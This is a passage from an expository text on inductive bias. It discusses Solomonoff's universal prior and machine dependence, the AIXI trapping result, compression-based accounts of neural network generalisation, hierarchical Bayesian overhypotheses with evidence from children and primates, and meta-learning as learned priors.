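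But the guarantee follows from the hypothesis having a positive weight, whether or not that weight comes from simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* calls this property dominance and argues that it, rather than Occam's razor, makes the universal prior reliable. The coin-tossing definition uses a fair coin, which appears to build in a preference for short programs. A biased coin and many other random sources produce exactly the same family of priors, even though a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length.

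Defenders can reply that some preference for short programs is unavoidable. The weights can't total more than 1, so at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Any other positive threshold also limits how many hypotheses can reach it, so programs beyond some length must all have weights below that threshold. This argument is correct but constrains the prior little, because a prior could still favour longer programs up to a trillion bits.

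A better reply is that the weights determine how fast a learner learns. If the weight depends on program length, an environment with a 20-bit program adds at most 20 bits to the learner's total prediction loss, while one that needs a billion-bit program may add a billion, which is more than many learners will ever observe. Dominance ensures that the learner succeeds eventually, but a learner with limited data needs the true hypothesis to start with a substantial weight, and favouring short programs provides this only if the environment has a short program.

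### The choice of machine

How short a program is depends on the language it is written in. Defenders of this view answer with the invariance theorem, which holds because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching machines adds at most 1,000 bits to the complexity of any object, and so at most about that much to the bound on total loss. That is negligible for a learner that sees billions of symbols.

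But nothing limits the size of the translator. For any string, however irregular, some universal machine prints it when given a one-bit program. *Solomonoff induction* points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two machines first, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both as the data grow, but if we fix the data first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. A scientist with a finite data set is in the second situation. Even with two fixed machines, on some sequences their forecasts never converge.

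Researchers have looked for a universal machine natural enough to settle which one to use. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an attempt by Markus Müller. He imagined universal machines imitating one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones. He hoped to weight each machine by how often it would appear in the long run, but no stable set of frequencies exists. One could instead require a short translator to and from an agreed reference machine, but the choice of reference machine is arbitrary.

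Neth argued in 2023 that defenders of the simplicity prior face a dilemma. They answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the objection that it is arbitrary by arguing that different versions of the prior agree in the long run. But two approximations may never agree, so defenders who rely on approximations can't use long-run agreement to answer the second objection.

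### A universal prior that traps an agent

A bad choice of machine adds a fixed number of bits to a pure predictor's total loss, but Leike and Hutter show that it can harm an agent far more. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI has a universal prior over environments that respond to its actions, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, we can define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. We can then define a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.005. The new prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight.

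While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If the agent departed from the policy, it could expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore keeps to the policy whenever its expected reward for doing so under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01, and so never discovers that departing would go unpunished.

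As a pure predictor, the new prior is nearly as good as the ordinary one, to which it can lose fewer than eight bits in total. As a guide to action it can be disastrous. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives a reward for each binary symbol it predicts correctly. A prior of this kind can keep AIXI to a policy that is right one time in three, when tossing a coin would be right half the time. (An agent that cared only about its next reward would escape, because no threat about the future would deter it.)

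The result also affects Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed definition of intelligence as an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable choice of the machine that defines the prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum, while an AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

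They suggest ways to avoid this problem. One is to rule out such machines as unnatural, but that requires an account of what makes a machine natural, which is still missing. Another is to add a rule that makes the agent explore more than its prior recommends. The agent then eventually does well on average whichever machine it uses, but like other agents that explore persistently, it risks walking into traps. A universal prior therefore gives much less assurance of good actions than of good predictions.

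### Random labels and real data

Defenders treat the universal prior as an ideal and don't expect anyone to run it. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" that working methods approach as they get more computing power. *Solomonoff induction* objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal on some machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method.

A more recent argument relies less on the ideal and more on evidence about real data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data can be compressed, unlike random labels, and that neural networks favour compressible answers.

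The claim about random labels comes from a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than longer strings, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all labellings, almost all of which are incompressible.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a theorem of their own. Suppose that n examples get random labels from C classes. A classifier that gives every class the same probability loses log C bits per label, with logarithms to base 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, no classifier p improves on this by more than

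(K(p) + 2 log K(p) + log(1/δ) + c) / n

bits per label, where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. If the classifier predicts well, most labels need only a short code, and these codes together with the classifier make up a full description of the labels. Random labels almost never have a description much shorter than the plain list. With ten classes, a million examples and a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe, the saving is at most about 0.1 bits per label out of 3.3. A network can still memorise random labels, but its own description must then be about as long as the list.

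Real data are different. The researchers used an ordinary file compressor to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed size was 837 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 gigabytes when shuffled.

They also compressed labels by the method used in the proof. They trained a network, compressed its weights, used its predictions to encode the labels, and added up the size of everything, including the code. The total was much smaller than the plain list of labels for most of the tables they tried, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

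This evidence shows that real data are far from uniformly random, but hardly anyone thought otherwise. It does not yet show that one bias suits all real data sets, because two data sets can both be compressible but have quite different patterns.

### Networks outside their own field

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a network's bias extends beyond the field it was designed for by training vision networks on tables. A convolutional network is designed to detect local patterns that mean the same thing anywhere in a picture. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a small image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's assumptions about pictures were wrong, but it still predicted new rows well. A mathematical bound on its error, based only on its training error and compressed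 size, came close to its actual error. The researchers conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the network's success.

They also tested language models of the time on number sequences generated by short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produced it. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version, with 175 billion weights, than in much smaller ones.

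GPT-3 had read an enormous amount of human text, so it could have learned this preference. The researchers therefore turned to GPT-2 models with random weights and no training. They generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols and measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that yields the sequence when repeated. Simple sequences came up far more often than they would by chance. The researchers then generated 100,000 sequences of a hundred symbols from each model, and found these average complexities:

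| Version of GPT-2 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36. With so many samples, the difference from 98.00 is certainly real, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. By this measure, a language model gets nearly all of its preference for simplicity from its data. The measure is crude because it detects only exact repetition. Still, the results are at least as strong evidence that learners can acquire their priors as they are for an inbuilt preference for simplicity.

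### A preference strong enough to matter

The small difference in the averages illustrates a general problem. A learner can strongly prefer each simple answer to each complex one and still usually produce something complex, because there are so many more complex answers. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2 to the power K, so the probability of each function must halve with every extra bit of complexity just to stop the total probability at each level from growing.

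Mingard and colleagues found almost exactly this balance in their seven-input networks. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and estimated its complexity with a standard compression method. At the normal spread of starting weights, the halving of each function's probability roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so the networks were about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. At the wider spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, yet complex functions dominated and predictions were worse. The balance is sensitive to how fast probability falls with complexity. If the probability of a function fell as 2 to the power −0.9K, functions of complexity 100 would have about a thousand times the total probability of those near zero.

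In another experiment, the researchers stopped their learners from using any function above a chosen complexity. All of them did best when the limit matched the complexity of the target. As the limit rose, a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the data made steadily more errors, but the error rate of the network with the normal spread barely changed, because it rarely used the complex functions.

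Similar patterns appeared when the team trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. A wider spread of starting weights made predictions worse, and on the digits the advantage of the simpler networks shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the labels. These networks were too big for the team to calculate the likelihoods (how probable the training data are under different functions), so it relied on their resemblance to the small networks to argue that the same principles apply. The team claims only to explain why large networks generalise at all, and thinks much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that arise during training.

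Mingard and colleagues liken their networks to Solomonoff's method, since both keep all hypotheses available and exponentially favour the simple ones. *Solomonoff induction* accepts the measurements but rejects the suggestion that the networks' prior stands in for a universal one. That prior is the bias of a particular kind of network, aligned with a particular kind of compression, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

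### One flexible model for every problem

Wilson (2025) draws on this work in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to recommend a model that can represent almost anything, combined with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Griffiths's eighth-degree polynomials did badly with ten data points because nothing favoured the lower powers. Wilson penalises higher powers more heavily, so that the model uses them only when it needs them to fit the data. In his tests, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial, on simple and complex targets and at every sample size.

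Goldblum and colleagues tried the same idea on images. They combined a small network that did well on small data sets with a large network that did well on large data sets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better of the two networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72%, three points below the small network alone. This is a modest success, and all three tests used photographs.

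They also ask whether people need to choose a suitable model for each problem. Suppose that an engineer tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. The probability is above 99% that its error on new examples will exceed its test error by less than 3.4 percentage points. So even if different problems need different models, a machine could in principle choose them by trial, without human insight into each problem. But the calculation doesn't guarantee that any of the 100 million models is good. The researchers also concede that transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot carry out many short algorithms, because they spend a limited amount of computation on each input.

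### Simple models and small classes

The remaining dispute is over whether simplicity explains any of this success. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that statistical learning theory supports a form of Occam's razor, but they point out that it applies to classes of rules. If a class is small or inflexible, few of its rules can fit the training data by luck, so a good fit is probably a sign of a good rule. The individual rules need not be simple, since a class of 1,000 very complicated rules has the same guarantee as a class of 1,000 short ones. Conversely, the curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, yet they can match any yes-or-no labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

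These theorems do not explain the success of large networks. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is very flexible. Recent explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation the way the classical theorems do for classes. They argue that calling the networks' bias "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an accepted principle of method.

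Wilson presents a theorem that seems to provide the link. Choose a prior P over a countable list of rules before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent training examples. If P favours short descriptions, a rule that fits the data and compresses well must also predict well. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a description of 1,000 bits adds at most about 8 percentage points to the training error, and one of 10,000 bits adds at most 26. Nobody can compute the shortest description, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on its length.

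Bounds of this kind can be informative for real networks. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used one in 2022 to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. He adds that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do, which helps explain why adding weights can improve predictions.

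Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the strength of such bounds comes from the prior. The theorem holds for any prior chosen in advance, including one that gives the shortest codes to the most convoluted rules. The bound is tight only if the rules that fit the data have high prior probability, and that depends on the problem. Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the structure of real data, which is the assumption the critics want justified.

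Wilson stresses that the prior need not include the truth or describe how the network was trained, because a badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. He seems right that the theorem can certify a particular network without assuming that the world is simple. It requires only that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. But the critics also seem right that this does not explain why networks trained on real data compress so well in ordinary codes.

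Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations, one of which is that the world is simple. Chen proposed in 2025 that people should treat simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature, as a basic principle of induction that has no deeper justification. The critics think that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that asserting that the world is simple does little to explain the success. Goldblum and colleagues likewise acknowledge that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real data sets.

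Alternatively, people may make the data simple by how they collect, sort and standardise them. This is plausible for a curated scientific database but less so for text gathered in bulk from the internet, where people do little more than identify it as language.

A more cautious explanation applies to one field at a time. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good at finding. Other fields might have similar regularities, but someone would have to check, especially as some experiments have found tasks on which a preference for simplicity hurts performance. A defender who accepts this explanation mostly agrees that only facts about an environment can justify a bias, but would still expect the same facts to hold across many fields.

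## The view that priors can be learned from experience

A third view is that a learner can acquire a bias that suits its environment through experience, so it need not start with one. The GPT-2 measurements suggest this, since those networks had almost no preference for simple sequences before training and a strong one afterwards. Psychologists have developed the idea in most detail with hierarchical Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to both hypotheses and overhypotheses and update them from the same data. *Learning Overhypotheses* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2006) offers these models as an answer to the common complaint that Bayesian theories of the mind can be made to fit almost any behaviour by choosing the right prior. The theorist has much less to choose when the model learns its prior from data.

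### Three bags of marbles

The example of the bags comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A short calculation shows how a learner could come to believe that all the marbles in any one bag are the same colour.

Suppose a learner considers only two overhypotheses, and its hyperprior gives each a probability of 1/2. The first is "uniform bags", in which all the marbles in a bag are the same colour, black or white with equal probability. The second is "fair draws", in which each marble is independently black or white with equal probability. The learner draws five marbles from each of three bags and gets five white from the first, five black from the second and five white from the third.

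If bags are uniform, the only uncertainty is the colour of each bag, so these draws have a probability of (1/2)³, or 1/8. If all draws are fair, the probability is (1/2)¹⁵, or 1/32,768. The first probability is 4,096 times the second, so the odds are now 4,096 to 1 in favour of uniform bags. The first marble from each bag made no difference, because its probability was 1/2 under both overhypotheses. Each of the twelve later marbles doubled the odds because it matched the first marble from its bag.

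The learner now draws one white marble from a fourth bag. This leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability that the next marble from that bag is white is

(4,096/4,097) × 1 + (1/4,097) × 1/2 ≈ 0.9999.

Without the first three bags, the learner would have made a forecast of only 3/4 after seeing the same white marble. The learner found out from those bags how bags work, but still had only even odds of guessing the colour of the fourth bag's first marble.

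If the hyperprior gives uniform bags zero weight, their odds stay at zero and the learner keeps forecasting 1/2, no matter how many uniform bags it opens. A very small weight only delays learning, as it did with the alternating balls, because each matching marble doubles the odds of uniform bags.

A single mixed bag rules out the overhypothesis that all bags are uniform, just as giving it zero weight would. After a thousand uniform bags and one mixed bag, this learner would be certain of fair draws and would give every draw a 1/2 chance of being white. It needs an overhypothesis that allows exceptions, for example that nine bags in ten are uniform and the rest give fair draws. The three bags above favour this over fair draws everywhere by about 3,000 to 1. If the fourth bag is mixed, the odds drop to about 300 to 1, and after drawing one white marble from a fifth bag, the learner would still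 give the next marble from that bag about a 0.95 chance of being white.

### Degrees of uniformity

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, replace this short list of overhypotheses with a continuous range. Two numbers describe a stack of black and white marbles. One, which we can call b, is the average share of white marbles across all the bags. The other, α, describes how closely each bag follows that average. When α is small, bags are nearly all one colour, and when it is large, every bag has about the same mixture. If a learner knows both numbers and has drawn w white marbles in n draws from a bag, the probability that the next one is white is

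(w + αb) / (n + α).

The table shows the forecasts when half of all marbles are white.

| α | After one white marble | After five white marbles |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (uniform bags) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| very large (fair draws) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learner infers both α and b from the bags it has seen. Its hyperprior makes all values of b equally likely and gives α an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which slightly favours uniform bags. A mixed bag now raises the learner's estimate of α only slightly.

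Kemp and colleagues compared this model with a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and others. People imagined visiting an island and meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that almost all members of the tribe were brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on twenty earlier tribes, in which skin colour was always uniform and obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. After one member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would have the same skin colour, but it needed many more examples before it predicted that most of the tribe were obese. A version with α and b fixed predicted 75% for both traits, because the data on earlier tribes could not affect its predictions for a new one. The model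 can reproduce the pattern of people's answers, but this doesn't show that people learned their assumptions the same way, because Kemp and colleagues invented the data on the twenty tribes.

An overhypothesis about colour should also cover colours the learner has never seen. If a green marble comes out of a new bag, a learner who believes that each bag has a single colour will expect more green, but one who believes that each bag is either all black or all white won't know what to expect. The model of Kemp and colleagues can handle green because they allowed for extra colours from the start. They also assumed that the learner recognises a new colour as a colour.

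### How children could learn that shape matters

By about age two, children who hear a name for a new object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape rather than those of the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It makes words easier to learn because children then often need only one labelled example.

Linda Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that children can acquire the shape bias through training. Over eight weeks they taught 17-month-olds names such as "zup" for four made-up categories. The two objects in each category had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The researchers then showed the children a new object and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three choices, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The children chose the shape match 88% of the time when the object belonged to a category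 from the training, and 70% of the time when it belonged to an unfamiliar one, at an age when children do not normally show this preference. A replication gave 66% and 65%, where guessing would give 33%. The trained children also learned more object names outside the laboratory.

Kemp and colleagues explain how eight objects can teach a preference for shape matches. They treat each named category as a bag and its objects as marbles, with a separate α for each feature (shape, colour and texture). The paired objects show that α is small for shape and large for the other features, so the model also prefers shape matches in new categories.

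The model also gives advice on teaching. Suppose that a teacher has 64 marbles to show, drawn from uniform bags. If all 64 come from different bags, they reveal nothing about variation within bags. If 32 come from each of two bags, the learner knows those two bags well but can say little about bags in general. The best plan is to show two marbles from each of 32 bags. (The learner with only two overhypotheses would disagree. It would become more confident after fifteen matching marbles from one bag than after five from each of three, because it takes for granted that all bags follow the same rule.)

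One of Smith's results does not fit the model, which predicts that names do not matter as long as children know which objects belong together. Some children received the same training without the names, hearing phrases like "here is one, here is another". They learned to match the familiar objects by shape but did not extend this to new objects. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realised that each pair formed a category, but they accept that the model may need to give language a special role.

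Children must also learn where the shape bias does not apply. Sand is still sand in any shape, so material is a better guide for substances. An extended version of the model sorts categories into kinds as it learns and gives each kind its own overhypothesis. After two examples each of two solid objects and two substances, it matched new solids by shape and new substances by material, without being told how many kinds there were. Children may find this harder. When Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of children an early shape bias and another an early material bias, only the first group learned the bias it was taught.

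### Abstract knowledge that arrives first

In a hierarchical model, a learner can acquire general knowledge before particular facts, although the opposite order seems more natural. The online tutorial *Hierarchical models* demonstrates this with bags that all contain red and blue marbles in a ratio of two to one. A learner who draws one marble from each of twelve bags gets a good estimate of the overall mixture while still knowing little about any particular bag. If all twelve marbles come from the same bag, the learner gets a good estimate of that bag's mixture before the overall one.

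Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, named this effect the blessing of abstraction. They asked whether an infant could learn what causes are in general or whether this understanding has to be innate. Their simulated learner observed events in 50 systems of four variables each. It had to work out which variables influenced which in each system and, at the same time, which general laws of causation held in all of them. It chose among 691 possible theories, each a combination of up to five laws from a list of eleven. In the correct theory, some variables are interventions, meaning that nothing in the system affects them and each affects at most one other variable. The researchers gave all 691 theories equal prior probability, so a preference for simple theories could not explain the results.

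In most runs the learner found the correct theory after fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it worked out individual systems as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start. With the same total number of observations, learning was very slow from five systems but fast from 500, even with only a few observations of each.

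If abstract knowledge can be acquired this quickly, then finding it in a young infant is weaker evidence that it is innate. But the simulation made the task easier than an infant's. The 691 theories included the true one, which generated the data. The learner also had a perceptual cue that marked the interventions, comparable to an infant's feeling of having done something itself. Learning was extremely slow without any such cue, but it was quick even when the cue marked only half of the interventions. Goodman and colleagues call their position "minimal nativism," in which a few simple innate detectors help powerful general-purpose learning.

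The blessing of abstraction also depends on how much the particular cases differ. Suppose someone weighs four apples from each of five trees, and apples on the same tree typically differ from the tree's average by 10 grams. The average of four apples then estimates their tree's true average to within about 5 grams. If the trees' own averages typically differ by only 2 grams, the average of all twenty apples estimates the orchard's average to within about 2.4 grams, so the general fact is easier to learn. If the trees differ by 20 grams, the typical error for the orchard rises to about 9 grams, and each tree's average is easier to learn than the orchard's. The twenty apples then provide little more evidence about the orchard than five apples from five different trees would.

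The psychologist Samuel Gershman makes the same argument for hierarchical models in general. He adds that data always bear more directly on the lower levels, because fewer random steps separate them from the data. In an experiment that varied how widely the specific cases differed, he found both fast and slow learning of the abstract level within the same task. So a learner can count on the blessing of abstraction only in certain environments.

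### Infants, monkeys and chimpanzees

The simulations show what an ideal learner could do. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, tested whether nine-month-olds form overhypotheses, using boxes in place of Goodman's bags. An experimenter took four objects from each of three boxes. Objects from the same box had the same shape but different colours. She then took an object of a new shape from a fourth box, followed by a second object that either matched its shape or did not. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and these infants looked at the mismatched pair for 14.3 seconds on average and at the matched pair for 11.3 seconds.

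To check whether the infants simply liked mismatched pairs, the researchers showed other infants the same final pairs, but with the odd object visibly coming from the first box, where its shape belonged. These infants looked at both pairs for about the same time. The results were similar in another version of the experiment, in which each box had a single colour and mixed shapes.

In a further control without the first three boxes, infants tended to look longer at the pair with matching shapes. This was the opposite of the original pattern, which suggests that the three boxes had created the expectation. The evidence for colour is weaker, because looking times with and without the boxes did not differ significantly. The experiments make it likely that nine-month-olds can form an overhypothesis in a few minutes, but they do not show that infants acquired their everyday assumptions about objects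 in the same way.

Other primates do less well. Felsche, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the use of overhypotheses by children and capuchin monkeys*, sampled rewards from containers that were sorted either by type or by size. They then drew a small, attractive reward from one new container and a large, unattractive one from another, and let participants choose which container to take a second, unseen item from. The first container is the better choice if containers are sorted by type, and the second is better if they are sorted by size. Children aged four and five chose the first container in an average of 4.3 of 6 trials when rewards were sorted by type and 2.7 when they were sorted by size. Eleven capuchin monkeys chose at random in both cases. However, they also chose at random in a simpler task that required no generalisation to new containers, so they may have failed for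 some reason other than an inability to form overhypotheses.

In *How can I find what I want?*, Felsche, Völter and colleagues (2024) made the task more like foraging. Participants searched four containers themselves. For some, each container held only good items or only poor ones, and for others, each held an even mixture. Everyone then got two new containers, both secretly filled with poor items. Someone who has learned that containers are uniform should give up on the first one quickly. The researchers adapted the model of Kemp and colleagues to this task, and it predicted that about 40% of participants would switch after one poor item if the earlier containers had been uniform, and 15% if they had been mixed.

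The 212 children, aged three to five, switched after an average of 33 seconds in the uniform condition and 47 seconds in the mixed one. The 30 chimpanzees showed a smaller difference, and there was no conclusive evidence of a difference in the 22 capuchins. These results suggest that the ability to learn overhypotheses varies between species. If so, a learner must already have the capacity to acquire priors before it starts learning.

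### Assumptions in perception

Researchers who study perception use "hyperprior" more loosely, for any very general assumption that shapes how the brain interprets its input. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy defend theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its picture of the world when the predictions fail. One hyperprior they describe is the assumption that only one object occupies a given place at a given time.

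In 2008 Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston used this assumption to explain binocular rivalry. When an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, people usually see only the face for a few seconds, then only the house, and so on. A blend would account for the input to both eyes, but it has a very low prior probability because a face and a house cannot be in the same place. A face alone has a higher prior probability but leaves the other eye's input unexplained. The resulting errors eventually make perception switch to the house, which leaves the input from the face unexplained, so perception later switches back.

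The assumption that each place holds only one object is an overhypothesis, because it limits what a scene can contain without specifying what is in it. Binocular rivalry is some evidence that the brain relies on this assumption, but it does not show whether the assumption is innate or learned.

There is more direct evidence about learning in the case of light. A shaded disc that is brighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is brighter at the bottom looks like a dent, as they would if lit from above. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004), Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst tested whether experience can change this assumption. People touched the shapes as they looked at them, and the bumps and dents they felt matched a light source in a different direction from the one each person had assumed. Afterwards, their judgements from sight alone had moved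 towards the new direction, and the change carried over to a different visual task. The experiment shows that adults continue to adjust a basic assumption about their surroundings, though the assumption itself may not have come from experience.

### Machines that learn from many tasks

Machine learning researchers developed a similar idea, called meta-learning. A learner improves with practice on each of many related tasks, and an outer process adjusts the learner itself so that it improves faster on the next one.

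Jonathan Baxter worked out how much this can save in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Suppose that a network has some weights that all tasks share, which pick out useful features of the input, and some that are specific to each task. With n tasks to learn together, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows roughly in proportion to

a + b/n,

where a reflects the size of the task-specific part and b the size of the shared part. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, a single task needs about 1,010 units of data. With 100 tasks, each one needs only about 20, because the tasks split the cost of learning the shared part. As the number of tasks grows, the requirement falls towards 10, which is what a learner would need if it had known the right features from the start.

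This is Baxter's counterpart to the blessing of abstraction, and it has similar conditions. The tasks must come from a common source, and the same features must suit all of them. The learner also chooses its bias from a given family, so if no bias in that family suits the tasks, learning more tasks together will not help.

In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) use an example about insects to explain the close connection between meta-learning and Bayesian inference. A biologist has found three members of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the average lengths of insect species have a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives a forecast of about 13.8 centimetres, slightly below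 the three insects' average of 14.3, because species that large are uncommon.

Suppose nobody tells a neural network these facts. For each of many species, it sees a few specimens, forecasts the length of the next one, and receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. In 1975 John Aitchison proved that no forecasting method has a higher average score than Bayes' rule with the true distribution of species as its prior. Any other forecast scores lower on average, by an amount that depends on how far it is from the Bayesian one. Training that raises the network's score therefore moves its forecasts towards the Bayesian ones. If the network is flexible enough and training succeeds, it will answer "about 13.8" even though nobody wrote down a prior and the network never explicitly applies Bayes' rule.

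Binz and colleagues point out that this works even when exact Bayesian calculations would take too long or require probabilities that nobody can write down. But the network's forecasts are best only on average over the kinds of species it trained on. The set of training tasks serves as the prior, so a network trained on one continent's insects is not guaranteed to forecast well for another's.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this connection to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a neural network. The prior was over simple artificial languages, such as one in which every string is some As followed by the same number of Bs. They generated many languages from the prior and trained a network to learn each one from a few examples. Like the Bayesian model, the network could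 then learn new artificial languages from little data. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences, as neural networks can.

Another system from 2025, TabPFN, applies the same method to tables of data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained it on millions of artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. Given a real table, it predicts the missing entries in a column without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better than earlier methods.

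Both systems show that a network can learn a rich prior from examples. But neither network discovered which prior suits the world, because the researchers designed the artificial languages and tables. A learner that gets its tasks from the world, as a child does and as a language model arguably does when it trains on human text, fits this view more closely.

### Where the top level comes from

A learner that acquires its prior needs a hyperprior, and one that also acquires its hyperprior needs a prior at a still higher level. Kemp and colleagues accept that the highest level must be in place before learning begins. They aim to add levels until the assumptions at the top are simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. Kemp's *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2008) describes the extreme case, a strong empiricism on which little is innate beyond the sense organs and one general-purpose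 learning method.

The marble arithmetic gives some support to the reply that the top level can be weak, because the exact weights there hardly matter when a learner has plenty of evidence. If the hyperprior gives the right overhypothesis a weight a thousand times too small, the learner needs only ten more matching marbles to make up for it. Kemp and colleagues likewise found that changing the average value their hyperprior gave to α made little difference to the model's overall pattern of predictions.

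However, what the model can learn depends on which overhypotheses it can consider. Before any marbles are drawn, it is set up to divide the world into bags and their contents, treat colour as a feature, and use what is true of some bags as evidence about others. Kemp and colleagues say that their learner searches a space of overhypotheses that is fixed in advance. They add that a child could still appear to invent new ideas, because the ideas a learner is currently considering may be only a small part of those it could reach. This reasonably explains how learning can look creative, but the space must still include the right overhypothesis from the beginning.

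Some overhypotheses also can't be separated by anything the learner sees before a certain date. One example is that bags are uniform if opened before that date and hold fair draws otherwise. Until then, this grue-like rival gives every observation the same probability as the plain hypothesis that all bags are uniform, so the odds between the two stay where the hyperprior put them. If the hyperprior treated them equally and the learner had by then ruled out everything else, then after drawing one white marble from the first bag opened after the date, the learner would give only a 3/4 probability to the next marble from that bag being white, despite having seen a million uniform bags. For the learner to do better, the hyperprior must favour the plain version, and no earlier experience with bags can supply that preference. A preference for short descriptions might supply it, if the learner's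 language has a word for "uniform" and none for the grue-like rival.

Adding levels does not avoid the no-free-lunch theorem either, because all the levels together still amount to a single prior over the bags. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the single prior would look very complicated, whereas the hierarchical model produces it from simple assumptions about α and b. The hierarchy therefore compactly specifies a bias that is flexible in some respects and rigid in others. A learner can learn from experience how uniform bags are, but something else, perhaps evolution in animals, has to make it think in terms of bags.

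## The view that the important biases must be built in

People who hold the fourth view accept that learners can adjust their priors, but they think experience comes too late, or contains too little information, to supply the most important ones. On this view, those priors have to be built in, by evolution in animals and by engineers in machines.

### A sense of similarity

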